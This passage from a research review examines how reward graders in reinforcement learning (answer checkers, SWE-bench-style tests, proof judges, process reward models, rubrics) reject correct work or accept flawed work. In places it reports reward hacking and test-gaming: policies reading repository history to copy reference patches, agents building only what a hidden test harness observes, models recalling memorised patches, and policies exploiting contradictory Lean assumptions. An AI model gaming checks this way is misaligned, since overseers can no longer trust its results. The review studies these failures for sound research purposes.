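The audits so far all assume that the reference answer is correct and complete. Xin rewrites it, and the language models used by Xu and Huang compare responses with it. So these audits would miss most correct responses that a checker rejected because the reference was wrong or incomplete. Xu and colleagues happened to find three questions with wrong references.

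A subtler problem is a reference that omits some correct answers. Suppose a question asks for a prime between 20 and 30 and the reference is 23. A model that answers 29 is right, but a checker that compares its answer with the reference will reject it, even if the checker recognizes algebraically equivalent forms.

In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang accidentally found many correct answers that had been marked wrong. An earlier study had used a model's supposedly wrong answers as reference answers to test whether a policy could learn from bad data. Zhu and Kang read 20 of these answers and found that eight were correct. They then had GPT-5 Pro list all the valid answers to each question and removed every "wrong" answer that matched one. The original references were incomplete for 9.0% of the questions. Incomplete references and failed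 comparisons together led them to remove 16.4% of the data.

The 16.4%, like TinyV's 38.5%, is the share of rejected answers that were correct. It is hard to reconcile with the first sample, because if the true share were 16.4%, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct answers only about 1% of the time. But a final manual check of 100 judgements found no errors. Zhu and Kang treat 16% as a minimum.

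They also measured how often people write wrong references for BIRD, a dataset of questions that a model must translate into database queries. The grader compares the result of the model's query with the result of the reference query. Zhu and Kang corrected a random sample of 600 items by hand, with a second person verifying each correction, and had to change 372 (62%). BIRD was already notorious for its errors, so this rate is weak evidence about mathematical datasets.

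Across five models, training on the original 600 items gave 5.7% to 12.1% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. False negatives can't account for the whole difference, because a wrong reference answer not only denies reward to the right answer but also rewards any response that makes the same mistake. This is worse than the effect of an overly strict answer checker, which only denies the reward.

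### Judges that have no reference answer

Some questions have no reference answer, so a judge must decide from the question and the response alone. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested how well this works in *Variation in Verification*. They had 15 language models judge one another's solutions to 2,347 mathematical problems, as well as questions on general knowledge and reasoning. The researchers knew the right answers but didn't show them to the judges. They measured each problem's difficulty by the average success rate of the 15 models.

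Judges recognised correct solutions less often as the problems got harder, but their ability to spot wrong solutions showed no such trend. Gupta and Joshi's figures, quoted earlier, illustrate how steeply false negatives can increase with difficulty.

Zhou and colleagues traced some of these false negatives to the judges' own mistakes. A judge often solves the problem itself and compares its answer with the one in the response. If its own answer is wrong, as can happen on hard problems, it rejects a correct solution. Another language model checked the false negatives on hard problems and found such mistakes in 39.1% of them.

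More capable judges were much more accurate on problems of medium difficulty but barely more accurate on hard ones, where accuracy in mathematics levelled off at around 65% (guessing would give 50%). The judges were models from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones should handle many of those problems. Accuracy would probably still be low wherever a policy attempts problems that its judge can't solve.

Huang and colleagues found that an answer checker rejected more of the correct answers from stronger models than from weaker ones. The judges in Zhou's study rejected slightly fewer of the stronger models' correct answers, but they also accepted far more of those models' wrong answers, because these contained fewer obvious mistakes. One judge caught 68% of a weaker model's wrong mathematical solutions but only 17% of a stronger model's.

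### Form or reasoning?

Nearly all the false negatives that these studies counted in answer checkers involve the form of the answer. Every class in the TinyV taxonomy describes a difference in how two answers look, and Xin's rewrites were designed to change only an answer's appearance. None of the studies sorted the rejected responses by the method used, so they can't show whether checkers reject correct answers more often when the method is unusual.

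Unconventional methods might be penalized somewhat, because a method can affect the form of its result. In the C(n, 4) example at the start, the task is to count the crossings of a polygon's diagonals. A solver who notices that every four corners give one crossing will naturally write C(n, 4). One who adds up the crossings diagonal by diagonal is more likely to end with the written-out formula, and would lose the reward if the checker rejected that form. A study could measure this effect by labelling the method in each correct response and comparing rejection rates across methods, ideally for responses to the same question.

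Rejecting a valid solution because the reference answer is incomplete comes closer to penalizing unusual thinking than rejecting the expected solution because it is written differently. Incomplete reference answers account for a good part of the false negatives that Zhu and Kang found. However, the model may have reached its different solution by an ordinary method.

Of the graders covered here, only the judges in Zhou's study read the reasoning, so only they could reject a response because its argument was unfamiliar. In about 61% of their false negatives on hard problems, the analysis found no mistake in the judge's own solution. In some of these cases, the judge may have failed to follow a sound but unexpected argument, but the study doesn't separate this from other causes.

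## Do software tests reject working programs that were written differently?

A test suite runs a program and checks the results, so it can't penalise an unusual algorithm directly. If the task description specifies the output exactly, as in a self-contained programming puzzle, a correct solution will normally pass however it was written. Most of the known false negatives come from tasks based on real software projects, where the tests may also check names, messages and extra features that the description doesn't include.

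### Tests from a project's history

The best-known tasks of this kind are in SWE-bench, a benchmark built from public Python projects. Each task starts from an issue (a bug report or feature request) that a programmer has already resolved with a pull request, a proposed change to the code that came with new tests. The model is given the issue and the code from before the change, and writes a patch. The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of hidden tests. One set failed before the programmer's change and passed after it, and the other checks that existing features still work. In training, the reward is usually 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

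Before accepting a task, the people who build these collections check that the old code fails the tests and that the programmer's own patch (the reference patch) passes them. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* that this proves a patch can earn the reward, but not that every correct patch will. The programmer wrote the tests with the finished patch at hand and had no reason to avoid calling its new functions by name.

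OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that analyses Python code. The task is to make pylint's diagrams show the types that programmers declare for their variables. The reference patch does this with a new function called get_annotation, and the new test file imports that function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. If a model solves the problem but calls its function something else, Python stops with an import error before it runs any test in the file, and the patch fails.

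### OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks

OpenAI had already tried to remove such tasks in 2024. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench problems, and the 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified. The February 2026 audit covered 138 of these, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any flaws they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks:

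| Flaw | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Share of all 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests enforce unstated implementation details | 35.5% | 9.8% |
| Tests check functions that the description doesn't request | 18.8% | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 1.4% |

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model kept failing. The last column gives minimum figures because it assumes that the other 362 tasks have no flaws. By that count, about a tenth of SWE-bench Verified tasks have overly strict tests. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since o3 could have passed some strict tests by happening to choose the expected name.

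The second row of the table covers cases like a pull request to sympy, a mathematics library, that fixed three issues in one function. The benchmark's description mentions only one of them, but the tests check all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

In an earlier study, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) reviewed 40 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved and judged 14 of them invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was flawed. The flawed tasks in OpenAI's audit alone make up 16% of the benchmark.

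In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and AI agents supervised by a researcher confirmed 200 of them (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and this review confirmed 249 (34.1%).

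Besides overly strict tests, the 30% includes misleading descriptions, descriptions that omit requirements, and tests so weak that an incomplete solution can pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents chose them for 4.1%.

### The same flaws in training data

These audits cover benchmarks, which developers use to measure models rather than to train them. But developers build training sets from pull requests in the same way, usually without having engineers review each task. Two audits from late 2026 show that overly strict tests are common in those training sets too.

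Zhang and colleagues audited SWE-Gym, a popular training set. Two AI models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, examined every check in the tests that fail before a patch and must pass after it. If either suspected that a check was too strict, each model wrote an alternative patch that followed the issue but differed in the suspect detail, then ran the tests on it. The researchers counted a task as flawed if the tests rejected an alternative patch and the model that wrote it judged the patch a reasonable reading of the issue. They found 1,091 of the 2,001 tasks (55%) flawed.

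Two of the researchers also judged 45 of the suspect checks without knowing the models' verdicts. Both concluded that 33 of them depended on something the model couldn't have known. The 33 included all eight checks from tasks that a small model had never solved, but only 25 of the 37 from tasks it had sometimes solved. The 55% may therefore be somewhat too high.

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a lower rate in three other training sets. An AI judge wrote correct patches that differed from the reference patch and scored them with the program that computes the reward in training. It classified the tests as too strict in 17.6% of 17,861 tasks, with rates from 8% to 23% across the sets. In one of these tasks, the reported issue was that a program's help text omitted an option. The judge's patch added the option, and the program displayed it correctly, but the patch scored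 0 because the test requires the function that prints the help text to return it as well.

The 55% and 17.6% figures differ partly because they are based on different definitions. About half of the flaws in SWE-Gym involve behaviour that the issue doesn't ask for. Liu and colleagues put many such tasks in a separate category and fixed them by rewriting the issues.

Both percentages are shares of tasks whose tests can reject a correct patch, not false-negative rates. The share of correct patches actually rejected depends on how often models write the expected version.

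The flaws mostly concern details, as with answer checkers. Besides unrequested behaviour, Zhang and colleagues list unstated interfaces (such as function names), exact strings and arbitrary design choices, each of which appears in about a fifth of the flawed tasks. Only requiring particular design choices comes close to penalising an unconventional approach. But a programmer who structures a solution differently is also more likely to use different function names, so a strict test may indirectly penalise the structure.

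### Training on overly strict tests

Zhang and colleagues also tested how these flaws affect training. A small Qwen model attempted each of 512 sampled SWE-Gym tasks eight times. Tests were overly strict in 74% of the tasks it never solved, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Labels that human annotators made for an earlier study show a similar gap, 61% against 21%. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) likewise found far more low-quality tasks among those its model never solved.

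Many of the tasks that look too hard for a model may therefore be impossible to pass without information the task doesn't give. For example, one SWE-Gym task requires an exact error message that the issue doesn't include. The model failed all eight attempts, but succeeded in seven after the researchers added a sentence stating the message.

Tasks that the model never solves do little harm in GRPO beyond wasting computing time, since all their rewards are 0. Flawed tasks that the model sometimes solves do more damage. They made up 17% of the tasks in the sample and almost 20% of the groups with mixed rewards.

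One such task comes from pandas, a data-analysis library. The task is to add a warning that a certain way of passing in data will stop working, but the issue doesn't give the wording. The hidden test requires the project's own two-sentence warning. In one group of eight rollouts, all added a warning. Two reproduced the project's text and earned a reward of 1, while four others failed only the test that checks the wording. The training update therefore favoured the project's wording over several fixes that apparently worked.

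To estimate how many rejections were wrong, the researchers removed the suspect checks and reran the tests. On 20 sometimes-solved tasks where they could remove all of these checks, 30% of the rejected rollouts then passed.

They then used GRPO to train the Qwen model on different sets of 512 tasks, with three runs per set. One set contained original tasks, and another contained audited tasks of similar difficulty. For a third, they took the original set and replaced every task that the model had never solved, which is a common way to filter training data. The table shows the average percentage of new tasks that the models solved:

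| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (model before training) | 57.2 | 53.8 |
| Original tasks | 60.2 | 53.5 |
| Original tasks, never-solved ones replaced | 61.3 | 51.4 |
| Audited tasks | 62.6 | 56.2 |

Training on audited tasks gave scores 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on the two benchmarks than training on the original tasks. Results from individual runs overlap on each benchmark, but averaged across the two, every audited run gained more than every original run. Replacing the never-solved tasks didn't reliably help, probably because the sometimes-solved tasks still gave misleading rewards.

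The gap might be wider with ordinary training data. The researchers had already excluded many poor tasks from the original set, so only 28% of its tasks had overly strict tests that they couldn't repair. They also scored each run at its best point, which leaves out any later decline. On a separate set of 100 tasks, the original runs peaked at 52.5% after 30 steps and fell to 48.0% by step 80, while the audited runs ended at 53.0%.

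This is the best evidence so far that overly strict tests harm training, but it doesn't isolate their effect. The two sets share only 314 tasks, and the audited set contains more hard tasks that the model can solve. Zhang and colleagues say they can't separate the benefit of having more such tasks from that of removing misleading rewards.

Other experiments make it even harder to isolate the effect of strict tests. The Qwen Team removed tasks with unclear descriptions or mismatched tests and saw gains on two of three benchmarks. Liu and colleagues got better results from 7,500 tasks that their judge had approved than from 7,500 that it had mostly rejected, but more of the rejections were for weak tests than for strict ones. Comparing models trained on the same tasks with strict and with relaxed tests would settle the question, but none of these experiments does so.

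### Recalling or guessing the hidden detail

A model can pass an overly strict test if it has memorized the programmer's code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of these, from the web framework Django, requires a new parameter called edit_only that the task description doesn't explicitly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to Django's addition of a parameter with that name around version 4.1. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

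The rollouts that matched the pandas warning probably relied on the same kind of memory, since the pandas code is public and the warning's wording would be hard to guess. If so, the model was rewarded partly for remembering one project's code, which is unlikely to help with a private project it has never seen.

A model can also earn a reward by guessing a requirement that the issue leaves out. In another SWE-Gym task, the issue is a request for one function to return its results in pages, but the tests require the same change to a second function. Of 40 rollouts, 30 failed only the test of the second function. Only one rollout changed both functions, and it was the only one to earn a reward. If this happens often enough, such rewards could teach a policy to make changes that nobody requested.

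A policy can also pass an overly strict test by looking up the answer, if it has access to it. Liu and colleagues describe a training run in which the project's later history, including the reference patch, was still stored with the code. The share of rollouts that used commands to access that history rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. This shortcut helps on any task, but when the test is overly strict, it may be the only dependable way to earn the reward.

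Coding agents also adapt to tests without any training. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to build a reusable software library. In 12 runs, the agents could use hidden tests but saw only the test names and results. In seven of these, the agent put some of the tested behaviour into a demonstration program instead of the library, and one planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". This never happened in the six runs without the tests. The tests were fair, so the study doesn't show how agents respond to overly strict ones, but it suggests that agents will readily build whatever the tests check.

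### Tests written by language models

Developers increasingly use language models to write tests, partly to catch incorrect patches that the original tests accept. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, to write tests that would reject specific incorrect patches for 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference patch, so each would have rejected at least one correct solution.

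This is a high rate, but it comes from one older model and very few tasks. Most of the tests were probably just broken. Rajan re-checked six of them and found an ordinary bug in each, such as a wrong import path or a check that contradicted the documentation. *RPG* (2025) found far fewer errors in tests that models had adapted for new code, with 90 or 91 out of 100 rated correct in a manual check. Adapting a test is presumably easier than inventing one that catches a specific mistake.

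Running a new test on the reference patch catches the errors that Rajan counted, but not tests that the reference patch passes and other correct patches fail. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used language models to write additional tests for SWE-bench Verified, with a step for removing dependence on the reference patch. Even so, according to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), an inspection of all 500 tasks found 53 with new tests tied to the reference patch's particular behaviour. The researchers corrected or removed these tests before the main evaluation.

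### Tests that accept incorrect programs

The additional tests were meant to expose false positives, which are also common. Yu and colleagues collected 11,041 patches that were written by 30 leading coding agents and had passed the original tests. Their stronger tests rejected 2,184 of these patches (19.78%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

Some of these rejections are debatable. In one Django task, the stronger tests reject 25 patches that don't convert a password to text before passing it on. The conversion matters only if the password is stored as something other than text, such as a number. Yu and colleagues consider these patches incorrect, but their summary of the issue doesn't mention non-text passwords, so the new test is arguably too strict.

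False positives may do less harm in training than their number suggests. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small model on 250 short Python problems from the MBPP benchmark. Some runs used the original tests, about three per problem, and others used a set of about a hundred. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two groups finished only 0.20 points apart on new problems. The larger set wasn't entirely reliable either. Of the programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set, Zhang could confirm only 48% as wrong.

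Results for larger tasks are mixed. Liu and colleagues trained a model twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with weak tests and once with stronger ones. The run with stronger tests scored 59.1% on SWE-bench Verified after 200 steps, while the run with weak tests never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. In the SWE-Gym study, adding tests that caught about a quarter of the false positives made no detectable difference.

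The same set of tests can reject correct programs and accept incorrect ones. *CodeAssay* (2026), a benchmark whose developers audited its tests, compared the verdicts on 1,890 programs before and after the audit. The repaired tests accepted 87 programs that the old ones had rejected, and rejected 83 that the old ones had accepted. The overall pass rate hardly moved, even though 9% of the verdicts changed.

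## Do graders mark down valid proofs and reasoning steps that look unfamiliar?

A judge that grades proofs checks the argument as well as the result, unlike an answer checker or test suite, so it can penalise an unusual method directly. At least one study reports this, but none of the studies below measured how often it happens. Judges also give flawed proofs too many marks, especially when they have no reference solution.

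### Why a correct final answer isn't enough

Many proof problems have no final answer. In one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, contestants must prove that certain digits are all greater than a given number. The problem includes the conclusion, so graders can grade only the argument.

A faulty argument can lead to a correct final answer. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 people with olympiad experience judge more than 5,000 proofs by language models. On problems with final answers, requiring a valid proof as well as a correct answer lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 8% and that of OpenAI's o3 by almost 30%. An answer checker would have rewarded the solutions with correct answers but faulty proofs.

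A judge usually gets a reference solution and a marking scheme. For a proof, the reference solution is a complete argument known to be correct. The marking scheme is a rubric for a single problem that lists which steps earn marks and which mistakes lose them. Most of the studies here use the olympiad scale of 0 to 7.

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* includes the marking scheme for a problem about the roots of a polynomial. The official solution uses the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share one) to show that two neighbouring coefficients are zero, then derives a contradiction. The scheme gives 1 point for simplifying the problem, 2 for the pigeonhole argument, 2 for the neighbouring zeros and 2 for the contradiction. It accepts either of two arguments for the contradiction because the official solution contains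 both. A proof that doesn't use the pigeonhole principle has no obvious way to earn the 2 points for that argument, unless the judge finds another step that serves the same purpose.

A language model wrote these schemes from the official solutions, and experts considered about 85% of them reasonable. The experts complained, among other things, that partial marks usually followed the official solution. For one contest problem, the organisers' scheme gave partial marks for the strength of the bound a contestant proved, while the model's scheme gave them for steps in the official solution. A contestant who proved a weaker bound by another method could therefore earn marks only under the organisers' scheme.

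### Valid proofs that lost marks

The same study developed a judge called ProofGrader, which runs o3 five times with the reference solution and marking scheme and combines the scores. Its instructions tell it to give credit for valid alternative methods. Experts also marked the 435 model-written proofs in the test set. ProofGrader's score was more than one point below the experts' on 12.2% of them and more than one point above on 10.8%, a total of 23%. When two experts marked the same proof, they differed by more than a point 12.5% of the time.

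The developers read 50 of the larger disagreements to find the causes. The clearest false negative was on a problem from the Asia Pacific Mathematical Olympiad, where DeepSeek-R1 wrote down some wrong equations, then started again and gave a valid proof. Human graders mark only the final argument, but ProofGrader also counted the abandoned attempt, which can bring a fully correct proof's score close to zero. In the coordinate proof described earlier, it rejected everything that depended on one mislabelled point. It also sometimes penalised the same error twice, so that a partly correct solution got no marks.

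In these cases the judge objected to the write-up, not the method. Unusual methods may still be more exposed to this kind of error, because a reference solution that uses a different method gives the judge little help in deciding whether a slip invalidates the solution or is trivial.

More direct evidence comes from a university course. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had a graduate teaching assistant, an undergraduate teaching assistant and a language model independently grade 30 students' answers to a five-part proof question. The model, o3-mini, was a small OpenAI model from early 2025, and it had the instructor's solution and the rubric. Two copies graded each part, and a third chose between their verdicts.

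On solution quality, the two assistants picked the same rubric item 87% of the time. The model agreed with the graduate assistants 67% of the time and with the undergraduates 63%. The gap was widest on the last part of the question, where the assistants agreed with each other on 93% of the answers and with the model on 33%. The later parts build on the earlier ones, so a grader has to decide how much to penalize the student for an early mistake.

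When the model and the assistants disagreed, the model had often found a real mistake but treated it as more serious than the assistants did. It also lowered marks when students left out steps that the course allowed them to skip. It sometimes gave a lower mark because the student's approach was very different from the instructor's solution.

This last habit is the one that could discourage unconventional reasoning in training. But Mahinpei and colleagues don't report how often it occurred or how many of the marked-down approaches were fully valid. They also studied only one course and one model, and better judges may not have this habit.

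The demand for explicit steps could affect far more proofs, because a proof by any method can skip a step. But it would probably do less harm, because a policy can meet it by writing out more detail without changing its method.

### Grading without a reference solution

If judges penalise proofs for differing from the reference, one option is to remove it. ProofGrader's developers tried this with o3. Without a reference solution or marking scheme, o3 overscored weak proofs (those that experts had scored 0 to 2) by an average of 1.7 points. It gave one proof 7, calling it essentially correct. With both aids, it found that a key inequality failed for some values and gave the same proof 1.

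Removing the aids didn't help strong proofs either. Without the aids, the same judge scored proofs that experts had given 5 to 7 points an average of 0.8 points lower. It had become worse at telling good proofs from bad ones, which would weaken the training signal for every method. Valid proofs by unusual methods might be an exception, but the study doesn't report on them separately.

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a different pattern when it had 20 models grade 48 solutions to problems from the 2025 USA olympiad. The table shows how far some of the models' average scores were above or below the experts' scores.

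| Judge | With reference and scheme | With neither |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +0.96 | −0.60 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (reasoning mode) | +0.26 | −0.87 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | +1.94 | −1.00 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.90 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | +1.37 | +1.57 |
| GPT-4o | +3.06 | +0.80 |

Most judges here graded too generously when they had the aids, and several became too harsh without them. In the ProofGrader study, GPT-5 graded too generously with or without the aids, and more so without them.

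The difference probably arises because Ospanov and colleagues created the flawed solutions by inserting errors into correct reference proofs, so each solution still looked much like its reference. A judge that compares the two may miss the error because the rest matches closely. Without a reference, the judge may find the error but has no scheme for deciding how much credit the rest deserves.

The result shows that a flawed proof can earn undeserved marks by resembling the reference, but not whether a valid proof loses marks for differing from it, because every solution in the test followed the official route. In training, undeserved marks for the official route would still put unfamiliar routes at a disadvantage, because GRPO compares rollouts with each other.

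Complete proofs seem fairly safe from outright rejection. *RefGrader* (Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues, 2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro grade its own solutions to 90 difficult olympiad problems. With or without reference solutions, it generally gave 6 or 7 to solutions that human graders considered correct. Its errors were mostly in overrating incomplete solutions. However, the reasoning may have been familiar to the judge, since a model is likely to know the methods it uses.

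Dekoninck and colleagues also found that judges are good at the simpler decision of whether a proof is correct. GPT-5 matched the human verdict on 90.8% of proofs, while two human graders agreed with each other on 90.4%. The human graders had guidelines on which omissions to tolerate, meant to keep them from being too strict. The 90.8% doesn't separate valid proofs marked wrong from invalid proofs marked right, so GPT-5 could have rejected more or less than 9.2% of the valid proofs.

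### One reference solution or several

A less drastic change is to give the judge more than one reference. Mahdavi and colleagues collected many solutions to each problem from an online mathematics forum. A model sorted them into groups of similar solutions and used the group closest to the proof it was grading as its reference. It then identified the main ideas in that reference, divided 7 points among them and graded the proof against this scheme. A proof by induction could be compared with another proof by induction, even if the official solution used geometry.

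They tested the method on the 90 problems and on a second set of solutions by various models from the website MathArena. The table gives the average difference from the human score, in points out of 7.

| What the judge used | MathArena | 90 olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 2.32 | 1.76 |
| Closest reference | 2.27 | 1.58 |
| Closest reference and a scheme made from it | 1.49 | 1.26 |
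| The same, with marks for intermediate results | 1.26 | 1.20 |

The judge without a reference did worse than giving every solution the average mark, which would have been off by 1.87 points on MathArena and 1.68 on the other set. Adding the closest reference helped only a little, and most of the improvement came with the marking scheme.

The comparison leaves out a judge given one fixed official solution and a grading scheme made from it. Without that, we can't tell how much of the gain came from matching each proof to a similar reference, because all of it could have come from a good grading scheme.

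The last row of the table gives marks for an intermediate result, or an equivalent one, however the solver reached it. This suggests another way to make a marking scheme less dependent on the solver's method, but it helps only when different methods share intermediate results.

Even a large collection of references won't contain a new method. The closest match may then mislead the judge, because the judge must treat any contradiction with the reference as an error in the proof. This rule is reasonable for mathematical claims, since two correct proofs can't contradict each other. But they can define a symbol differently or split the problem into different cases, and a careless judge could mistake such differences for contradictions.

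### Turning proof grades into a training reward

In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) used a judge's marks to train a small model to write olympiad proofs. They collected about 5,000 problems and had Gemini 3 Pro write a marking scheme for each. The small model first learned to imitate proofs by a much larger DeepSeek model. It then trained with GRPO, writing 16 proofs per problem, and GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, scored each proof from 0 to 7.

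Partial marks make undercrediting less abrupt than a reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the judge gives a complete but unfamiliar proof 4 out of 7. The update still reinforces that proof if the others in the group average 2, but makes it less likely if they average 5. As with answer checkers, the unfamiliar proof is penalized once the policy has a more conventional way to score well.

To choose the judge's instructions, Qu and colleagues compared five prompts on 438 solutions that people had marked. They subtracted the problem's average mark from each solution's mark, as GRPO does, and measured how far the judge's result was from the human one. A strict version of ProofGrader's prompt did best, with an average error of 1.21 points, compared with 1.43 for the flexible version.

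Both versions tell the judge to accept a different valid method and to match its steps to equivalent items in the scheme. The flexible version adds that a proof shouldn't lose marks for omitting a step its method doesn't need. The strict version instead tells the judge to "auto-penalize" missing steps. Under that rule, a shorter valid proof could earn some marks for equivalent steps but lose others for omitting steps it didn't need.

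The strict prompt may have done better because weaker judges tend to be too generous. In ProofGrader's tests, strict instructions reduced the errors of two weaker judges that had been giving too many marks. The same instructions made o3 less accurate, and its average score fell from almost exactly right to 0.3 points too low. So a strong judge is better off with flexible instructions, while a weak one may need strict instructions even though they are riskier for unusual proofs.

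But rigidity alone doesn't explain the result, because another of the five prompts told the judge to follow the scheme exactly and had the largest error, 1.57. Qu and colleagues don't report errors by method of proof, so if unusual valid proofs were rare among the 438 solutions, a prompt that led the judge to mark them down could still have performed best.

They also found that showing the judge a reference solution slightly increased its error, from 1.19 to 1.26 points on a second test set, so they left the solution out. The judge therefore couldn't compare a proof directly with the reference solution, but a marking scheme can still contain that solution's approach.

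One of their published schemes could penalize a valid solution. The task is to count pairs of paths on a grid that never meet, and the answer is 1,750. The scheme gives 6 of the 7 points for steps in one method, which counts all pairs and subtracts those that meet, and 1 point for the final answer. Counting the permitted pairs directly, one diagonal of the grid at a time, is also valid, but a judge that applied the scheme literally would give that solution 1 out of 7. Another published scheme, for a geometry problem, avoids this by listing two separate approaches, each worth 7 points.

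Despite these risks, the training raised the model's score on the ProofGrader study's problems from 33.3% after the imitation stage to 44.9%, although its score on another set of olympiad proofs barely changed (39.5% to 40.0%). An experienced reviewer found its proofs clear and explicit but noted a strong preference for long calculations in geometry.

Qu and colleagues suspect that current reinforcement learning encourages this style over short proofs built on a clever idea. Their experiment can't show that the judge caused the preference, because most language models favour calculation and this one had also learned from another model's proofs. To test the judge's role, one could train the same model separately with route-bound and route-neutral grading schemes and compare the methods it uses.

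### Scoring each step

Developers train a process reward model on reasoning steps labeled good or bad, and how they label the steps affects how the model scores reasoning that goes wrong and then recovers.

A common approach to grading reasoning steps is to find the first error, then count the steps before it as good and the error and everything after it as bad. This makes sense for a short proof in which every line depends on the one before. It works less well for modern reasoning models, which often try an idea, notice a mistake, go back and try another.

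Suppose a model writes a ten-step rollout. It makes an error in step 3, notices it in step 5, and then gives a correct solution in steps 6 to 10 that doesn't use step 3. Under the first-error rule, only the first two steps are labeled good. The labels would be the same if the model had never noticed the error, so the rule gives no credit for recovering.

Penalizing bad steps can make the incentives even worse. With +1 for a good step and −1 for a bad one, the rollout that recovers scores 2 − 8 = −6, while a rollout that stops right after the error scores 2 − 1 = +1. Training would then teach the policy to stop after an error instead of correcting it, unless a reward for the final answer outweighs the difference.

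Some labellers stop at the first error and leave the later steps without labels. This doesn't directly train the process reward model to score those steps as bad, but it also gives the model no examples of a successful recovery, so its scores for such steps depend on how well it generalises. ProofGrader's treatment of the false start shows that a judge can penalise a recovery even without training on such labels.

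Another approach scores steps without human labels. A program takes the solution up to a given step, has a language model finish it many times and uses the fraction of correct final answers as the step's score. This method treats backtracking very differently, because a wrong step gets more credit when the model is better at correcting itself. If the model recovers from a wrong step in 80% of its attempts, that step scores 0.8.

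This would fit the earlier point that process reward models often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. The argument that they punish recovery is based mainly on how the labels work, not on a measured error rate.

The same grader may accept a wrong step written in a familiar style and reject a correct step that follows an admitted mistake. A policy trained on such scores would learn to sound confident and avoid admitting errors. Making the grader stricter overall would reduce undeserved credit for wrong steps, but it could also lead the grader to reject more correct steps that follow an admitted mistake.

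### Lean accepts any valid route

Lean avoids these problems because it doesn't compare proofs to a reference. A clumsy or surprising proof passes as easily as the textbook one, and false starts that the policy deletes before submitting don't count against the proof.

Lean's checker doesn't favor any method of proof, but some methods take more work to formalize. Lean has a large library of results, and a proof can cite any of them in a line. If a method relies on a theory that nobody has added to the library, the policy must first prove the background results itself. Training runs also limit proof length and checking time, so a valid proof can fail because it is too long or too slow to check. Policies will therefore tend to succeed more often with methods that the library covers well.

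Until recently, having to write in Lean also seriously limited what models could prove. In 2025, Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved four times as many university competition problems in ordinary language as the best Lean-based model solved in Lean. Models have since become much better at writing Lean, so this comparison is out of date.

The remaining weakness is the statement to be proved. A person or, often, a language model has to translate the problem into Lean, and the translation may be false even when the original is true. For example, "subtract 1 from n, then add 1, and you get n" is true in ordinary arithmetic. But subtraction on Lean's natural numbers never goes below zero, so 0 − 1 equals 0. If the translator declares n to be a natural number, the statement is false for n = 0 and nobody can prove it.

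Every rollout on such a problem gets a reward of 0, even if its reasoning would be correct for the problem the author intended. Like coding tasks that a policy never solves, these problems waste computing time but don't favour one method over another.

A translation can also make a problem too easy. If it accidentally includes two contradictory assumptions, anything follows from them, and the policy can earn the full reward by pointing out the contradiction. The policy can exploit this because looking for contradictory assumptions is often easier than solving the problem. Lean can't detect the mistake, because the proof is valid for the statement it received.

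## Do written rubrics mark down good answers that are short or organised differently?

They can, because a response loses reward for every listed point it leaves out, even if a good answer doesn't need that point. In the largest study of the problem, responses nearly tripled in length during training, while judges without the rubric thought the responses were getting worse. No published study seems to have counted how often a criterion excludes a valid answer, so most of the evidence on rigid rubrics is indirect.

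### From one reference answer to a reward

For *Rubrics as Rewards*, language models wrote rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, each from a single reference answer. In one version of the training, a judge gives a yes or no verdict on each criterion, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

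Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Essential criteria weigh 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Pitfalls weigh 0.9, and a response earns that weight by avoiding the mistake.

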